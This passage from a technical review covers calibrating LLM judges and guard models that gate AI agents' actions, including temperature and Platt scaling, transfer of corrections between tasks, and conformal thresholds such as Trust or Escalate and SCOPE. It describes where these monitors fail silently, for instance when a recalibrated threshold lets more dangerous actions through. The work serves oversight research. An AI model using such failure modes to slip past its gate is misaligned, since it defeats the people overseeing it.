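Guard models, which are trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, have similar problems. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets and found average ECEs from 11% to 29%. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the text. In a test on ten models' replies to jailbreak attacks, Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on Qwen's replies and 39.4% on Zephyr's, so a temperature fitted to one model's replies would have been wrong for the other's.

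Temperature scaling helped these guards much less than it helped Hu's moderators. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest alone and applied it to all the other datasets. On the datasets of model replies, it lowered the average ECE of eight guards by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points and raised the ninth's by 3.1 points. Hu drew the fitting and test items from the same mixture, which probably explains much of the difference. On XSTest itself, the first Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. A much larger test examines how fitted corrections perform on new tasks.

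Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which in effect sets an intercept without using labels. The operator gives the guard a blank input, measures its bias towards "safe", and corrects every later score for that bias. For prompts, this lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards. The sixth, a guard also called WildGuard, rated a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 and raised its ECE from 14% to 24%. On model replies, the method made seven of the nine guards worse. These results suggest that a blank input is a poor substitute for labelled cases.

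More recent work builds calibration into the guard's training. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a conversation and a log of an agent's tool calls. Training penalised the guard when its confidence in one form exceeded the average probability it gave to the correct label in the others. On three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats, one made up of agent logs, the average ECE was 7.9%, compared with 30.0% for the same training without the penalty. Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out cases from the training set, gave 18.5%.

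This is the closest of these guard experiments to an agent gate. A single temperature left most of the calibration error in place. Training the guard to be calibrated reduced the error more, but the guard still wasn't accurate. Its F1 score on the agent logs, which combines missed dangers and false alarms, was 66 out of 100, about the same as GPT-5.2's.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed what the score measures. Their guard hides parts of the text and tries to fill them in twice, once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe". It uses the difference in how well it succeeds as the log-odds. Its average ECE on seven datasets was 0.088, slightly better than the 0.095 of Llama Guard 3, its best-calibrated rival, and well below the 0.138 of Qwen3Guard 8B, one of the strongest guards at classification. Qwen3Guard also ranked cases slightly better, so an operator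 who could calibrate it on their own traffic might still prefer it.

### Hidden token probabilities

Temperature scaling in the form Hu used requires the judge's token probabilities, which an operator who uses a judge through an API may not get. Hu could read them from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from gpt-5.4-mini, so Safety-Flag reports no token-based ECE for the newer model. Pham and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

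OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. This temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks its words. It is different from the fitted T, and changing it does not calibrate a verdict. The changelog's entries for the later GPT-6 models do not mention log probabilities, so an operator has to test whether each one supports them.

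For older models, access to log probabilities depends on the settings. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, obtained them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. The reasoning setting may explain why Pham and colleagues had none for GPT-5.2. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted log probabilities as a confidence signal for labels received an empty list after turning on structured outputs, which force replies into a fixed format. Gates commonly need a fixed format so that software can read the verdict. An operator might therefore have to choose between a reasoning judge with a machine-readable verdict and a weaker judge with usable probabilities.

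Routing every provider through one common interface doesn't guarantee access to log probabilities. According to an undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's developer forum, Gemini does not support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not cover Gemini's own interface. Operators can be sure of keeping access only by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

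Reasoning may be less of an obstacle than the APIs. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) argues that corrections based on a single output token do not apply to judges that write out their reasoning first. But Hu read the probabilities of the two letters after R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B, had finished its reasoning. The ECE was 0.109 before any correction, lower than for any of the six main models. This was one run of one model, but it shows that the probabilities can still carry information after the model has reasoned.

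### Asking the judge for a number

The obvious substitute is the judge's stated confidence, which any provider's model can supply. In Safety-Flag, stated confidence had a lower ECE than raw token probabilities for all six models. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found the reverse on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated of the signals they compared, and confidence stated as a number was the worst. Neither signal can therefore be assumed to be better calibrated on a new task.

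After Hu fitted a temperature, token probabilities had the lower ECE for five of the six models, and OLMo was a narrow exception. They also ranked errors better for all six, which matters more for a gate because no correction can fix poor ranking. Measuring how often the model's answers agreed across five samples ranked errors worse still for five of the six, and used more compute.

An operator can convert stated confidence to log-odds and then fit temperature or Platt scaling. A stated 10 out of 10 must be capped at something like 0.99, because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds. A ten-point scale also allows few distinct thresholds. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If a judge gives nearly every verdict the same confidence,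 a threshold can barely separate them.

Larger models do better, though not uniformly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and the models had to state a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Almost all its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on two of the four question types.

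The best and worst results include two models from the same provider and generation, so a threshold tuned for "Google" would fail on one of them. GPT-5's score also varied with reasoning effort, from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level. Flash-Lite was overconfident, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question. A gate with the same τ for both would discard many of Claude's correct verdicts and act on many of Flash-Lite's wrong ones. The questions tested spatial reasoning, arithmetic, recall of exact words and facts that a model could not know, so the results are weak evidence about safety verdicts in particular. But they make it unlikely that stated confidence means the same thing across models.

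*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several prompts for eliciting confidence and found that stated confidence also varies with the wording of the request, though less in larger models. A correction fitted to answers on a scale of 1 to 10 should therefore not be applied to a gate whose prompt specifies a number between 0 and 1.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

A linear probe uses the judge's hidden states instead of its words. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent a token. Radharapu and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of a judge's output and trained a linear model to predict from it whether the verdict was correct, with the Brier score as the loss. They did not change the judge. Their judges compared pairs of answers, and the training data came from about 23,000 labelled pairs.

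The probes worked well on held-out pairs of the same kind. For a judge based on Llama 70B, the probe's ECE on questions with a correct answer was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.208 for agreement among ten samples. The probe also needed about a tenth as much computing as repeated sampling. On JudgeBench, a harder set from outside the training data, the same judge's ECE was 0.077 with the probe and 0.145 with stated confidence.

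On RewardBench, an easier outside set, the probes had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all six main judges. For one judge, the ECE was 0.190 with the probes and 0.007 with stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes give cautious estimates, which are too low for a judge that is nearly always right, while the usual overconfident estimates happen to be close to such a judge's accuracy. They suggest that cautious estimates suit safety-critical uses where false positives are harmful.

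The effect would be less desirable in a gate like AgentTrust, because a probe that underrates correct alarms would push some of them below τ and let more dangerous actions through. The operator would have to lower τ to compensate, which again requires labelled cases from the gate's own traffic. A probe also needs access to hidden states, so it works only with judges whose weights the operator can run, and the operator must train a new probe for each new judge.

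## A test of 1,176 transfers: does a calibration fitted on one task work on another?

Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same pool. Operators can rarely do this, because their labelled cases tend to come from a public benchmark or an earlier agent. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 transfers between tasks. In each transfer, they fitted a correction to a judge's scores on one task, the source, and applied it to the same judge's scores on another task, the target.

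### Thirteen judges, eight tasks

The tasks are school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, extracting answers from a passage, two sets of yes/no questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, summaries of dialogues, and short programs. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 items from each. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and rated the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. The corrections work the same way on a gate's danger scores.

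Fixed rules labeled most answers as correct or incorrect, for example by running unit tests on the programs. The summaries have the least reliable labels. A small language model labeled the borderline cases, which were 65% of the summaries, and a strict word-overlap rule would have matched only a third of the final labels.

Afrin and Shihab split each task's 40 items into groups of 24 and 16. When a task is the source, they fit the correction on the group of 24. When it is the target, they test the correction on the 24 and use the other 16 to provide labels for any method that needs them from the target. No label is used both to fit a correction and to test it.

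Eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs of source and target for each judge. Eight small open-weight judges, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, account for 448 transfers. Repeating the test on answers from another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, adds 448 more. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. The transfers reuse the same questions and judges, so they provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent trials. The confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole judges and whole tasks.

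### Temperature scaling transfers better than Platt scaling

The judges' raw scores were poor. On the Qwen answers, the eight small judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, while a judge that always output 0.5 would get 0.25. The table shows how much each correction changed the Brier score (negative is better) and how often it did harm, meaning it made the target Brier score worse than no correction.

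| Correction | Data used to fit it | Change in Brier score, Qwen answers | Harm | Change in Brier score, Llama answers | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 source labels | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Platt scaling | 24 source labels | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 labels from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
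| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

Temperature scaling fitted on another task usually helped, but did harm in about one transfer in eight. Platt scaling fitted the same way did harm in a third of transfers. Beta calibration and isotonic regression, which are more flexible, did about as badly.

A correction fitted on 16 labels from the target task did slightly better than one fitted on 168 labels from other tasks, and it roughly halved the harm rate. The differences in Brier score are small and the intervals overlap, but the 16 target labels gave the best or joint-best result in all ten random splits of the items. The harm rate of 9% is also based on few cases. A correction fitted only on the target task does not depend on the source task, so the 448 transfers contain only 64 distinct results, six of which were harmful.

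Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its intercept reflects how often answers were right on the source task. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same score. If 10% of the source answers were right, that score would be about 0.10, which would give a Brier score of 0.57 on a target task where 70% are right. When temperature scaling corrects overconfidence, it can at worst move every score to 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any task.

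Platt scaling's intercept helps when the task stays the same. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared corrections for the combined scores of several judges, fitted and tested on cases from the same datasets, and found Platt scaling far more reliable than temperature scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that, for models that revise code, replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling could raise the ECE by as much as 0.19. Platt scaling is therefore the better choice for an operator with plenty of labels from the gate's own traffic, while temperature scaling is better for one who has to borrow labels from elsewhere.

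The judges were still weak after the best correction. With sixteen labels from the target task, their average Brier score fell to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.5. The correction removed their false confidence, but their average AUC was only 0.61, so their scores contained little useful information.

### Stronger judges have more to lose

The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a better Brier score, 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the score in 55% of transfers and by 0.018 on average, while fitting it on 16 labels from the target task improved the score by 0.118.

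Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best raw score, 0.232. Source-fitted Platt scaling worsened it by 0.052, making Claude less accurate than a constant 0.5. With 16 target labels, Platt scaling improved the score by the same amount and did not worsen it on any task. Afrin and Shihab treat the trend as suggestive because it rests on one judge and eight tasks. It is plausible, though, since a judge with better probabilities has less error for a correction fitted on another task to remove. AgentTrust's judges are closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than to a one-billion-parameter model, so the poor transfer of Platt scaling for stronger judges matters more for gates than the average improvement among weak ones.

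### Why a change in accuracy is a poor warning

Afrin and Shihab prove that transfers with the same accuracy gap can be good or bad, so an operator cannot reliably spot a bad transfer from the gap alone. The accuracy gap is the difference between the shares of correct answers on the two tasks. For a gate, the equivalent is the change in the base rate of dangerous actions.

Suppose a judge gives half of all cases a score of 1/4 and the other half 3/4. On the source task and target A, a quarter of the low-scoring cases and three quarters of the high-scoring ones are correct, so the scores are calibrated. On target B, the two proportions are swapped. Half of all cases are correct on all three tasks, and the scores have the same distribution. The accuracy gap is therefore zero for both targets, but the calibration error is 0 on target A and 1/2 on target B.

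The gap in the example would be zero even if the judge ranked the cases perfectly. If every case scored 3/4 were correct and every case scored 1/4 were wrong, each score would be off by 1/4.

The accuracy gap was also a weak predictor in the experiment. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after source-fitted Platt scaling was 0.25 on the Qwen answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 on the Llama answers. It would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if the labels used to calculate the gap had also counted towards the outcome. On both sets of answers, the judge's raw Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better predictor of its Brier score after correction.

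Measuring the gap requires target labels. Afrin and Shihab show that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee to repair the scores using only unlabelled target cases. In a version of their proof adapted to a gate, agents at two companies upload identical-looking files to the same host, and a judge gives every upload the same score. A quarter of the uploads are theft at one company, and three quarters are at the other. A method given only the uploads and their scores receives the same information at both companies, so it must return the same probability of theft, q. If q is 1/2, it is wrong by 1/4 at both companies, and any other value is wrong by more at one of them. The error at the worse of the two is therefore at least 1/4, however many unlabelled uploads the method uses.

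### Importance weighting needs overlap

Importance weighting is meant to overcome that limit by adding an assumption. It gives source cases more weight if they are more common in the target than in the source, and less if they are rarer. Suppose 90% of the source cases are shell commands and 10% are database queries, while the target is half and half. Weighting each shell command by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each query by 0.5/0.1 = 5 makes the source mixture match the target's. Afrin and Shihab prove that a correction fitted with exact weights also minimises the loss on the target, provided that the same input is equally likely to be correct in both settings and every kind of target case also occurs in the source.

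In practice, someone has to estimate the weights. The usual method trains a classifier to tell target texts from source texts. If it gives a text x the probability c(x) of coming from the target, and ρ is the share of target texts in its training data, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

On the real tasks, the weights made no difference. Platt scaling had an average Brier score of 0.362 both with and without them. The classifier, which used word counts, separated the tasks almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.0. A mathematics problem looks nothing like a dialogue, for example, so no source item resembled the target enough to receive extra weight. After rescaling to an average of 1, the weights were nearly all equal.

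A faulty implementation could have produced the same result, so Afrin and Shihab also tested weighting on artificial shifts for which they knew the exact weights. When the two settings overlapped and weighting should have helped, their method lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the exact weights did. When they changed the relationship between scores and correctness, even the exact weights did not help. The failure on real tasks therefore came from the lack of overlap, at least as measured by word counts.

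The usual check on importance weights, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², would have missed this. It falls when a few cases dominate, but here it was 23.9 out of 24, which means only that the weights were nearly even. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found the same problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they used old logged answers to compare versions of a chat system. They raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the weighted estimates put only 47% of pairs of versions in the right order, about the same as guessing. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge put 94% in the right order.

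A better description of the cases might create more overlap. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* argues that full text contains too much information for weighting to work, so it weights cases using a structured summary of what explains the judge's errors. For a gate, such a summary might record the tool, the destination and whether the user asked for the action. Cases from two agents could then overlap even if the agents write very different commands.

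Correcting only for a new base rate did worse than importance weighting. Afrin and Shihab tried a form of Elkan's correction that estimates the new rate from unlabelled target scores. It helped on artificial data where only the base rate differed. On the real tasks, it made the Brier score 0.023 worse on average than that of the raw scores and did harm in 49% of transfers. The method had only 16 scores from which to estimate the rate, which probably made the estimate less reliable, but the result is still a reason for operators to be wary of adjusting a gate only for a new base rate.

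### A failure certificate that rarely detects failure

Afrin and Shihab also designed a certificate, a statistical test that can show that a transferred correction is badly calibrated on the target. It relies on the fact that calibration error is at least the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the average corrected score falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, the calibration error is at least 0.2.

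The certificate estimates this shortfall from labelled samples of both tasks and subtracts a margin for sampling error:

$$L = |\hat\pi_t-\hat\pi_s| - |\hat\mu_t-\hat\mu_s| - |\hat\pi_s-\hat\mu_s| - 4\varepsilon_s - 2\varepsilon_t$$

Here π is accuracy, μ is the average corrected score, and s and t stand for source and target. If L is above a chosen tolerance, the correction fails. A low L does not mean that the correction works, as target B shows.

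The test is weak because its margins are wide. For six candidate corrections and 95% confidence, ε is √(6.33/2n) for n labels. With 16 labels per task, ε is 0.44, so the certificate subtracts about 2.7 from a quantity that can't exceed 1. It rejected nothing in the 2,688 checks on real data. With 1,024 labels per task, it subtracts 0.33, so at a tolerance of 0.10 it rejects a correction only if the measured shortfall exceeds 0.43. Few bad corrections have a shortfall that large. In simulations with 1,024 labels per task, the certificate detected 13% of the corrections that exceeded the tolerance. It detected 2% with 512 labels and none with 256 or fewer.

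Anyone who has target labels can avoid some of this weakness by ignoring the source and comparing the average target score directly with target accuracy. The same margins then add up to 2ε, or 0.11 with 1,024 labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend such a check for each new setting. In their experiment, a calibration fitted on one version of a chat system passed for three other versions and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31. Their check suits estimates of average quality, for which only the average error matters. It is not enough for a gate, because the scores on target B would pass despite being off by 1/2 in every case.

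### Recalibrated scores and an unchanged threshold

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In another part of the experiment, Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, with a loss of 0.5 for each abstention. They then applied Platt scaling fitted on the seven other tasks and kept the threshold at 0.5. The average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728, and the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%.

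For example, suppose a judge gives ten answers a score of 0.98 each, and six are correct. The Brier score is 0.38. If each mistake carries a penalty of 1, accepting all ten answers leads to four mistakes and an average penalty of 0.4. A correction borrowed from another task lowers every score to 0.45, which improves the Brier score to 0.26. But the system abstains when a score is below 0.5, so it now abstains on all ten answers, and the average penalty rises to 0.5.

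With correct probabilities, 0.5 would be the best threshold for these costs, and the average cost could never exceed 0.5, the cost of always abstaining. A cost of 0.728 therefore means the corrected scores were badly wrong near the threshold. The exact figure is hard to reconcile with the stated costs, because if a mistake costs 1, accepting 37% of answers, getting every one wrong and abstaining on the rest would cost only 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685. The fall in accepted answers is more dependable than the cost figure.

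A similar drop could be dangerous in a gate like AgentTrust. If a correction fitted on another task halved the share of alarms that cleared τ, the gate would let through more of the dangerous actions, with no visible sign of failure. Temperature scaling can also cause this at any τ above 0.5. For example, a temperature of 3 turns a raw confidence of 0.95 into 0.73, which no longer clears a τ of 0.9. An operator who recalibrates a judge therefore also needs to reset τ and check the new miss and false-alarm rates on labelled cases from the gate's own traffic.

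### How far a few target labels go

Other studies also find that the first labels from a new task help the most. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) mapped judges' ratings on a five-point scale to human ratings, using four main judges and five datasets. Using all the available labels instead of 10% of them reduced the average error by only 4.3%. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) found that 60 target labels greatly reduced failures of conformal prediction, another kind of calibration, though mostly by increasing how often it returned "either".

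Subasic and colleagues found that the choice of task mattered more than the judge, the method or the number of labels. Nearly every method worked on datasets that applied the same criteria to every item, but none worked well on BiGGen Bench, which has separate criteria for each item. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each type of task and refitting it whenever the judge changes. An agent's actions also vary in type, so a gate may need separate corrections for, say, database exports and package installations, each with its own labels.

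Transfer can work well when only averages matter. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used judges' scores to estimate how people would rate chatbots on the Elo scale, a points system from chess. For five judges, reusing a correction from an older set of comparisons raised the average error only from 23.0 to 23.9 points on a newer set and from 32.0 to 32.3 on a French one. The test left out two Qwen judges because their scores had almost stopped predicting human preferences on the French set. One of them also reversed its preference in 47% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. An operator could find this warning sign without labels.

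Afrin and Shihab never moved a correction from one judge to another, so their results don't show what happens when a gate switches to a judge from another provider. The evidence from Kargi and Salinas, like Hu's temperatures, suggests that the old correction would work poorly on the new judge. Their correction multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by a fitted number, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 across eight judges on the same comparisons. A two-point lead therefore meant a 67% chance that people preferred the higher-scoring answer when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge, and a 77% chance when Qwen3.5-27B was.

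The tasks are also very different from agent safety. The judges marked summaries, programs and answers to questions, and they were given a reference answer, which no gate has. Most of the judges were small, and the two models that wrote the answers were smaller than nearly all of the judges.

Sixteen labels would not be enough to calibrate a gate. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a random sample of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no dangerous ones, and an operator would need to label about 1,600 actions to expect 16 dangerous ones. Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring actions would find dangerous ones faster. The operator can then weight each labelled action by the inverse of its chance of selection to recover the true mix of safe and dangerous actions. Importance weighting is reliable here as long as the sample includes some low-scoring actions, because the operator chose the selection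 rates and so knows the weights exactly.

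## Trust or Escalate and SCOPE: choosing a threshold that bounds the judge's errors

Temperature and Platt scaling correct a judge's scores, but the operator still has to derive a threshold from them. Conformal calibration sets the threshold directly. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, and a counting rule uses the judge's verdicts on labelled cases to find the most permissive threshold that should keep errors within that rate. The scores need not be calibrated probabilities, but they must separate the judge's mistakes from its correct verdicts.

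### Why old cases can bound errors on new ones

The basic argument is about ranks. Suppose a judge and a group of people have rated 99 answers from 1 to 5, and the gaps between the judge's rating and the human rating for each answer are sorted from smallest to largest. If a new answer is exchangeable with the others, meaning that all 100 could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old gaps. With n labelled cases and a permitted error rate α, the general rule uses the gap ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

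This works for any judge, but a poor judge makes the result useless. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied nine conformal methods to judges' ratings. When GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of summaries, the intervals were 2.4 to 2.9 points wide on a 1-to-5 scale. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports that the guarantee held for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion it tested. The criterion affected the width of the result much more than the choice of judge did.

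Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail for a gate. It fails if the agent changes or if attackers learn what the gate lets through. It also fails if the labelled actions come from a few long sessions, because actions within a session resemble each other.

### Trust or Escalate

An interval is of little use to a gate, which has to either act on a verdict or hand the case to someone else. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) therefore lets the judge abstain. The judge compares two answers and predicts which one people would prefer. The system accepts the verdict if the judge's confidence is at least τ. The aim is for at most a fraction α of accepted verdicts to disagree with people's preferences.

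To estimate confidence, the system uses "simulated annotators". It prompts the judge five times, each time with five example comparisons labelled by a different person, and averages the probabilities. On one set of chat answers, this cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUC from 0.64 to 0.72. The ECE still fell to 0.113 when the example labels were random, so much of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating people.

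To choose τ, the procedure starts with a very strict value such as 0.999 and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the highest error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors is at least δ. The procedure stops the first time the bound exceeds α and keeps the last τ that passed. With α and δ both at 0.10, τ passes with 22 correct verdicts and no errors but not with 21, because a judge that errs 10% of the time would get all 21 right in 11% of samples.

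Trying many thresholds normally raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. This method, called fixed sequence testing, avoids this by stopping at the first failure. It can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ.

The same procedure works for a cascade, in which a cheap judge goes first and passes the cases it declines to a stronger one. Each judge gets its own τ, calibrated on the cases that earlier judges declined. The procedure splits δ equally among the judges, so with three judges and δ = 0.10, each gets about 0.033. An operator who replaces one judge must refit its threshold and those of all later judges, because the new judge declines different cases.

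Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo with 500 labelled cases and 1,000 random splits of the data. The table compares the cascade with two simpler ways of setting a threshold for GPT-4-turbo alone. The target was 90% agreement with people on summaries and 85% on chat answers.

| Method | Summaries: verdicts kept | Summaries: splits that met the target | Chat: verdicts kept | Chat: splits that met the target |
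|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ set equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| τ tuned on the labelled cases, no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with fixed sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting τ to 0.85 almost never achieved the expected 85% agreement on chat answers. Tuning τ on labelled cases met the target about half the time, as expected, because a threshold that just meets the target on one sample is about as likely to fall short on the next as to exceed it. The cascade met the target in about 90% of splits, as δ = 0.10 implies, and kept about as many verdicts as the tuned threshold.

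The guarantee also held when the models under evaluation changed. Jung and colleagues calibrated on comparisons between some chatbots and tested on comparisons between others, and the cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits. At the 85% target, it kept 55% of verdicts instead of 63%. The guarantee may not hold for a gate applied to a new agent, because the chatbots were divided at random and the new ones were not systematically harder to judge. The frozen guardrail described earlier raised far more false alarms when the agent changed.

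The judges also tended to abstain on cases that people find hard. Human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on comparisons where the judges abstained and 90% on those they decided. The cases a gate leaves for a human reviewer are therefore likely to be harder than average.

### SCOPE's score and counting rule

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler confidence score and a less demanding rule. The judge again picks the better of two answers, but it sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. SCOPE averages the probability that the judge gives to the same answer in both orders, p̄, and converts it to an entropy:

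$$s = -[\,\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\,]$$

The entropy s is 0 when the judge is certain and peaks at 0.693 when p̄ is 0.5. If the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.95 in both orders, s is 0.20. If the judge gives an answer 0.98 when that answer comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, p̄ is 0.54 and s is 0.69, so a strong preference for whichever answer comes first counts as uncertainty. A similar fix would have suited Hu's Llama moderator, which favoured option (A).

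The score ranked errors better than a single call's token probability in almost every test. For Qwen2.5-14B on one benchmark, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The judges' stated confidence had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.50 on the three main benchmarks, no better than guessing. AgentTrust's first version used stated confidence. Its judges are much stronger than these Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but an operator should still check the AUC before calibrating a threshold. SCOPE needs token probabilities, which some providers hide.

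SCOPE then accepts as many verdicts as it can, starting with the most certain, subject to one condition on the labelled cases:

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} (e_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

Here e is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. At α = 0.10, each correct verdict lowers the sum by 0.1 and each error raises it by 0.9. With k errors among m accepted verdicts, the sum is k − 0.1m, so the condition becomes m ≥ 10(k + 1). The table compares this minimum m with the number that Trust or Escalate requires at δ = 0.10.

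| Errors among accepted verdicts | Accepted verdicts SCOPE needs | Accepted verdicts Trust or Escalate needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 30 | 52 |
| 9 | 100 | about 140 |

The condition can fail and then hold again as the threshold loosens. For example, ten correct verdicts meet it, an error on the eleventh breaks it, and nine more correct verdicts meet it again. SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that satisfies the condition, while Trust or Escalate stops at the first failure.

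The lower numbers come with a weaker guarantee. SCOPE's bound is an average over all the sets of labelled cases that an operator might have drawn. Some sets will give a threshold that lets through more than 10% errors, but the average across sets stays within 10%. Trust or Escalate limits the share of such sets to δ. An operator usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, so Trust or Escalate's guarantee is more useful.

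### A gap in SCOPE's proof

The proof of SCOPE's average guarantee is also flawed, because it treats the new case as interchangeable with the labelled ones even though only the labelled ones determined the threshold. Standard conformal proofs can justify such a step when the loss only rises or only falls as the threshold loosens. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, point out that this kind of loss can do both, since accepting a correct verdict lowers it and accepting a wrong one raises it. The usual finite-sample result therefore does not apply, and Lin and Dong claim only that their own version controls the error rate as the number of labelled cases grows without limit.

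Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its confidence scores are random. With ten labelled cases and α = 0.10, SCOPE accepts verdicts only if the judge gets all ten right, which happens 11% of the time. When that happens, the accepted verdicts are still wrong 20% of the time, twice the stated limit. Adding labelled cases would make SCOPE accept fewer verdicts without lowering their error rate. Trust or Escalate would need 22 correct verdicts in a row to start accepting, which this judge would produce less than 1% of the time.

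The gap matters less when the scores are informative and there are plenty of labels. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that control is still reliable when the labelled cases greatly outnumber the candidate thresholds. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. Both results favour testing a short list of thresholds over SCOPE's approach of trying every observed score.

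### How many verdicts SCOPE kept

SCOPE came very close to its target. Badshah and colleagues drew 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks: MT-Bench (assistants' answers over several turns), RewardBench (a mixed collection for testing reward models) and Chatbot Arena (users' votes between chatbots). They used half of each sample for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The four judges were three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B. They also tested the two smaller Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF, where people had compared answers for safety. The table gives the range across judges at α = 0.10. The hand-set rule accepted any verdict with a token probability above 0.90.

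| Benchmark | Error, all verdicts | Error, hand-set rule | Error, SCOPE | Verdicts SCOPE kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 21.7–26.9% | 18.4–25.1% | 9.7–9.9% | 25–54% |
| RewardBench | 12.0–24.3% | 9.4–21.1% | 9.8–9.9% | 59–98% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19.8–24.9% | 14.5–22.4% | 9.7–9.9% | 43–58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 32.6–32.8% | not reported | 9.4–9.5% | 14–20% |

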